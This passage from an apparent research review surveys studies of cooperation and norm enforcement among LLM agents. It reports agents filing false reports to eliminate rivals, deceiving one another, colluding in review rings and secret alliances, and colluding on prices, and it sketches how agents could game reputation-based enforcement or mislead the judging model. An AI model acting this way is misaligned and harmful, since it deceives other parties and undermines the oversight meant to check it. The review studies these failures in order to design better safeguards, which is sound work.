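| Information about successful peers | 17.6 |
| Both | about 23 |
| The vote | 27.1 |

The third figure, about 23 for the groups with both, is calculated from the other averages and the overall average of 21.0 that Gupta and colleagues report, which seems from their sample sizes to cover all four conditions. They did not directly test whether the vote alone was better than the combination. Still, the vote seems to have accounted for most of the improvement, especially in groups that began with selfish beliefs, which survived for 38.2 rounds with the vote alone. They suggest that selfish agents who can see their peers' results imitate whoever has just made a large catch.

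The vote didn't help every model. GPT-4o groups with only the vote lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models in this part of the study. The role of punishment among LLM agents is also unclear, because Gupta and colleagues removed it only in simulations of simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then collapsed faster.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting agents pass laws that fine members for large catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents drafted but then voted down laws that would have saved the group, some of which removed members. This shows that agents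 can write a good rule and still not adopt it, although designers may well prefer agents that refuse to sacrifice one another.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found signs that better reasoning makes groups of LLM agents less cooperative, which suggests that groups don't fail only because their members can't do the arithmetic. They compared ordinary LLMs with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally.

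Before contributing, each agent joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. In that institution, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. Spending a few tokens on punishment is enough to stop free-riding. If all seven agents join, one that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 15.4, because it would have received only 4.6 back from the pot. It loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it.

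Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
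| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The two o1 models clearly free-rode. O1-mini's explanations included the correct point that, without sanctions, it would earn the most by contributing nothing. But these models differ from Llama and GPT-4o in many ways besides how long they reason. The three versions of o3-mini make a better comparison because they differ only in reasoning effort. Their average contribution rose with effort, but free-riding fell and then rose, and the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The results therefore show that some reasoning models free-ride, but not that reasoning is the cause.

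The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment that inspired the game, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. None of the models punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o never punished at all. A reward transfers a token between agents, so the group loses nothing, whereas each punishment destroys four tokens in total. But a group that only gives rewards may be unable to restrain an agent that doesn't need them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understood deterrence, and because every group consisted of copies of one model, the experiment didn't test how a group would respond to a different kind of agent.

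### Making cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed six models and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When they played a game once without added rules, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most games. This further weakens the case that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The instructions also matter, because an agent told to maximise its own points should defect, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal.

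Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms to make full cooperation an equilibrium among rational agents. They proved that repeated play, reputations with a long enough record, mediators and contracts can each do this, though universal defection remains an equilibrium too. In the next table, 0 per cent is what the agents would earn if everyone defected, and 100 per cent is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

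| Mechanism | How it works | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, long record | New partners each round, with the records of their earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, short record | New partners each round, with their own records only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | The same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
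| Mediator | Agents may let a third party choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what they do | 80% | 100% |

A simple contract can make cooperation the better choice for each agent. In the prisoner's dilemma the models played, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the two agree that a lone defector must pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The models had to write such contracts themselves and choose one by vote. In most games, at least one proposal usually won everyone's approval, so a group needed only one member that could write a good contract.

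Reputation did badly, even though theory favours it. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. Under Stern Judging, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a bad partner keeps its good reputation. In these games the models saw only lists of past moves and had no shared rule for judging which defections were justified. The longer record contained enough information to judge this, but the models cooperated less when they had it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing versions that state a norm explicitly. The experiment also did not cover false reports, because the records were always accurate.

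The last column comes from replicator dynamics, which simulate users switching to whichever model earned more. Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection removed the models that handled the mechanism badly, and the rest cooperated almost all the time. This is encouraging evidence that cooperation can survive when users replace one model with another for selfish reasons. The six models never changed, however, so the result doesn't test continued learning. If developers trained a model on its own payoffs in these games, it might find weaknesses in contracts that none of the six had looked for.

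The models mostly justified cooperation by their own gain and almost never by conformity to a social norm, which suggests that they weren't following a norm in any strong sense. Tewolde and colleagues count this as an advantage, because prompting or fine-tuning a model to be more moral works only if its user or developer chooses to do it, while a good mechanism also works on selfish agents. But the payments in these contracts were automatic. Outside a simulation, somebody has to find out who defected and collect the money, which again raises the question of who bears the burden of enforcement.

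## What happens when agents exploit the enforcement?

Enforcement puts little burden on agents if they only have to report violators and someone else imposes the penalty. But agents can file false reports, and in a competition they have a reason to, because an agent gains when its rivals lose their place, whether or not those rivals did anything wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies how language-model agents use such a system when half of them are misaligned.

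### Three competitions

The agents competed in three simulated environments.

| Environment | What an agent does | Its reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Advertises a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as an opponent | 1 if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
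| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | The fish it catches | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Groups had 16 to 64 agents in the first two environments and 4 to 20 in the fishery. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. Every agent's prompt included the norms and a request to report violations. Agents earned nothing after the system removed them.

Ye and Steinhardt made agents misaligned in two ways. In some runs, they fine-tuned agents on bad advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents in these runs received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, Ye and Steinhardt used one of three prompts: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate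 competitors, or an explicit instruction to use reports to eliminate them.

### False reports against rivals

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the norms more often than the good agents, for instance by inventing product claims and faking endorsements. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many more false reports, although nobody had trained them to. One agent said it reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". With these false reports, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

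The same thing happened when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. Doubling the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports, but changing the number of competitors made no clear difference.

A report counted as false if a language model acting as judge had not flagged the target. A stronger judge found violations by 13 per cent of the agents that the first had cleared in the social media environment and 28 per cent in the chatbot environment, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. But this error affects reports by good and misaligned agents alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

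Agents can also deceive one another without any such fine-tuning. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between competing business agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims, although nothing in the set-up provoked such emails. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one.

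### Why the fishery differs

In the fishery, the fine-tuned misaligned agents mostly reported real violators, and immediate removal worked roughly as intended. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what an agent gains from each removal. Any advertiser can draw votes away from a rival, so removing an honest one is as useful as removing a cheat. A selfish fisher, by contrast, gains far more from removing an agent that takes 100 fish than from removing one that takes 10. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish and can replace at most 225 per round, so an agent that takes 100 uses up almost half of what the group can catch sustainably.

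Agents with aggressive prompts filed so many false reports in the fishery that most of the group was gone within three rounds, even though there was nothing about reports in their prompts. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents adapted to their environment, while the prompted ones attacked indiscriminately. However, the fine-tuned agents ran on an instruction-following version of the model and the prompted agents on a reasoning version, which may account for part of the difference.

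### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt tried four alternatives to immediate removal. In the simplest, a small language model reads the reporter's reason and what the accused did in the last three rounds, and the system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many invented reports. But every report requires a check, and a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

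Their next mechanism, Backfire, also removes the reporter if the report fails. It deters mass false reporting, but an honest agent that makes one mistake receives the same penalty as a habitual liar.

RepVote separates the two by keeping a record for each agent. If v of its reports have passed the check and f have failed, its reliability is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

with α = 2 and β = 1, as if every agent had begun with two valid reports and one false one. A new agent therefore has a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the system runs a check only when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone. After one failed report its reliability is 2/4, and it needs a further report to reach the threshold. Reports from habitual liars count for little, which also saves checks.

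An agent can get around RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. As long as fewer than a third are false, its reliability stays above 2/3 in the long run. EscRepVote closes this gap by making false reports count more than true ones and raising the penalty each time. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + 3·(1 + 2 + … + f))

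After ten valid and ten false reports, RepVote gives 12/23, or 0.52. If each false report counted three times without escalation, the result would be 12/43, or 0.28. With escalation, the ten false reports count as 165 reports, and the result is 12/178, or 0.07.

| Valid reports | False reports | Equal weights | False reports count three times | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
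| 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The reliability of an agent that lies half the time levels off at 0.50 or 0.25 without an escalating penalty for false reports, but keeps falling toward zero with one. Out of 1,000 reports, an agent can file 333 false ones and still end with a reliability of 2/3 if true and false reports are weighted equally, but only 17 under the escalating penalty.

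However, the formula doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. An honest agent whose reports fail 5 per cent of the time would have a reliability of only 0.20 after 1,000 reports. This hardly matters in a run of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would probably have to let old failures expire.

### No mechanism wins everywhere

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one removed over time. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. Each figure is based on eight runs.

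| Environment and misaligned agents | Immediate removal | Check first | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
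| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

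EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Its lowest score was 1.77, while every other mechanism scored 1.25 or below in at least one setting. It also needed less checking than the check-first mechanism in 8 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at abuse or demanded it, because agents that lie constantly soon get themselves removed. But it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots, which lied less blatantly. EscRepVote would be safer for an operator who doesn't know what attacks to expect, though one who expects crude attacks might prefer Backfire.

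Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test with four runs per setting, the same version of EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 against the fine-tuned advertisers, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against the chatbots told to win. The scores measure how well a mechanism picks its targets, not how many violators it catches. In some settings, EscRepVote removed violators more slowly than its competitors.

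### What a trained liar might do

Reliability affects only whether a report is checked. A small language model makes the final decision after reading text written by the accused and the accuser. An agent that learned to mislead this model could defeat all four mechanisms that use it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test such attacks.

Their agents also had little chance to learn. They were not trained in these environments and could adapt only to the last five rounds, which appeared in their prompts. They saw who had been removed but not whose reports had failed, so an agent that lied under EscRepVote could not tell that its reliability was falling. The penalty therefore filtered out false reports more than it deterred them. Agents trained on their own rewards might learn to file easy, accurate reports first and save the false ones for their strongest rivals.

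The comparison also does not show whether the remaining agents began to break fewer norms, because it scores only removals. Permanent removal is also a severe penalty when the enforcement system makes mistakes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes alternatives such as temporary exclusion and penalties that grow with repeated violations.

### Agents that act together

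A few of Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents sent messages asking others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor. EscRepVote's formula treats each reporter separately, so it offers no special protection against a group of agents that report together.

Academic peer review has the same weakness when reviewers compete with the authors they judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's. Ten agents formed two rings of five. Reviewers could give an outsider's paper a dishonestly low score, at a small risk of a temporary ban. The next table shows how often they did so.

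| Model | What ring members were told to maximise | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The ring's accepted papers | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Their own accepted papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | The ring's accepted papers | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Their own accepted papers | 26% | 15% |

A ring has a reason to sabotage outsiders, because this can free a place for any of its members. But language models in a ring still sabotaged more than non-members when only their own papers counted toward their goal. Among simple agents that only calculated their expected gain, members did not sabotage more (14 per cent, against 17 per cent for non-members). Being in a ring thus made the language models more hostile than their goal required. The prompt listed sabotage as an option, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have thought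 of it themselves.

Choosing reviewers at random offers some protection. If each paper gets R reviewers from a pool of A agents, and its author has m allies in the pool, the chance that at least one reviewer is an ally is at most

R·m / (A − 1)

In a pool of 10,000 agents with four randomly assigned reviewers per paper, a member of a ring of 20 has a 0.76 per cent chance of being reviewed by at least one ally. If allies can ask to review the paper and each request succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the chance is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86 per cent, however large the pool. Ye and Steinhardt's agents choose whom to report, so a ring could target its reports in the same way. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could sometimes require an agent to review another agent picked at random.

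Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested secret alliances in a text version of Cleanup, where each of four agents can freeze a neighbour for five steps. They offered agents a private channel to one partner, or private strategic advice for the pair, and told them this was unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted both offers at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen 58 per cent of the time.

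In games between four small models, once two agents had allied, the other two almost stopped cleaning and freezing others, and their scores levelled off. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality was 0.94 without an alliance, 0.67 with a private channel and 0.79 with private advice. An alliance can thus take control of a sanction that every agent is free to use. The private channel result is better evidence for this, because Zeng and Rudzicz wrote the advice to favour the pair. Both results come from only three series of games per condition.

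Capable agents can sometimes defend themselves against a pair of dishonest agents. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the honest agents compared reports, discounted the false ones and earned more than the attackers. These agents could weigh an accusation against what else they knew about the accuser, which a formula that only counts failed reports can't do.

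### Agreements to ignore a rule

Agents may also cooperate in not enforcing a norm. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents checked each other's programming work and could approve it only after seeing the complete log. Logs had at least 2,000 characters, but messages were limited to 200, so every approval broke the rule. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so approving usually earned more points than following the rule. Once a pair had begun to approve each other's work anyway, Cahyono changed one condition at a time and measured the share of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

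| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty may have been too small, since losing 10 points only cancels the reward for a correct approval. But agents also kept the habit after the reward ended, when they no longer gained anything from it.

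Replacing one agent in a pair worked only if the reward had stopped. The new agent then always followed the rule, though its partner often kept breaking it. When the reward continued, the new pair broke the rule together within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. Undesirable norms can therefore also pass the replacement test.

"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty work, the agents approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had learned to ignore a rule that nobody could follow, and fixing the rule worked better than punishing the agents.

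### Punishing the wrong agents

An agent may misuse punishment without gaining anything from it. In the berry experiment, learners began by hitting neighbours that had broken no taboo. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found more persistent misuse in Qwen 2.5 models playing a four-player public goods game. An agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more to the common pot received more punishment. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, mainly punished low contributors.

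When agents could punish, they contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer tokens in the last round, whereas people in the human experiments had contributed about 12 more. Teo found no sign that the agents retaliated, but punishment was anonymous, so they could not have known whom to retaliate against. These are small, older models, and the reversal at the largest size suggests the results may not carry over to current models.

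People do retaliate against those who punish them. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews experiments in which cooperators became less willing to punish free riders who could retaliate, and cooperation broke down. Ye and Steinhardt's agents never learned who had reported them, which protects liars as well as honest reporters.

### Punishment that protects a cartel

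Even accurate punishment can uphold a harmful norm. Two sellers can cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense, and each can deter the other from undercutting by threatening a price war. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) studied this in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, using agents that learned to set prices by Q-learning. Without communicating, pairs of sellers averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (full collusion).

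Their remedy is to penalise retaliation. A seller learns from

r′ = r − λ·D

where D is the difference between how it acts after its rival has undercut it and how it acts otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it charges a low price 90 per cent of the time after being undercut and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, D is 0.8. The method also feeds each agent invented experiences in which undercutting went unpunished. With both parts and λ at 0.2, the collusion score fell to 0.003, and prices fell from about 1.82 to 1.47. The penalty alone achieved only part of this. It also worked in a simulation with three sellers, but the proof that it removes collusion based on retaliation covers only two.

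Unlike Ye and Steinhardt's agents, these agents trained on their own rewards. But like other built-in penalties, the method requires control over how every seller learns. It also penalises treating violators worse than others, even though groups uphold useful norms this way. The designer therefore has to specify which reactions harm outsiders and penalise only those.

An outside enforcer doesn't need access to the agents' training. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one on pairs of language-model firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the 90 runs without intervention. A written ban in the firms' prompts brought no reliable improvement. When a program monitored the market and applied sanctions from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent. The program used public market results,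 so no firm could trigger a sanction just by accusing its rival. This was possible because the way firms divide a market can be seen from production figures, but a rule against misleading advertisements would still need somebody to judge whether an advertisement is misleading.
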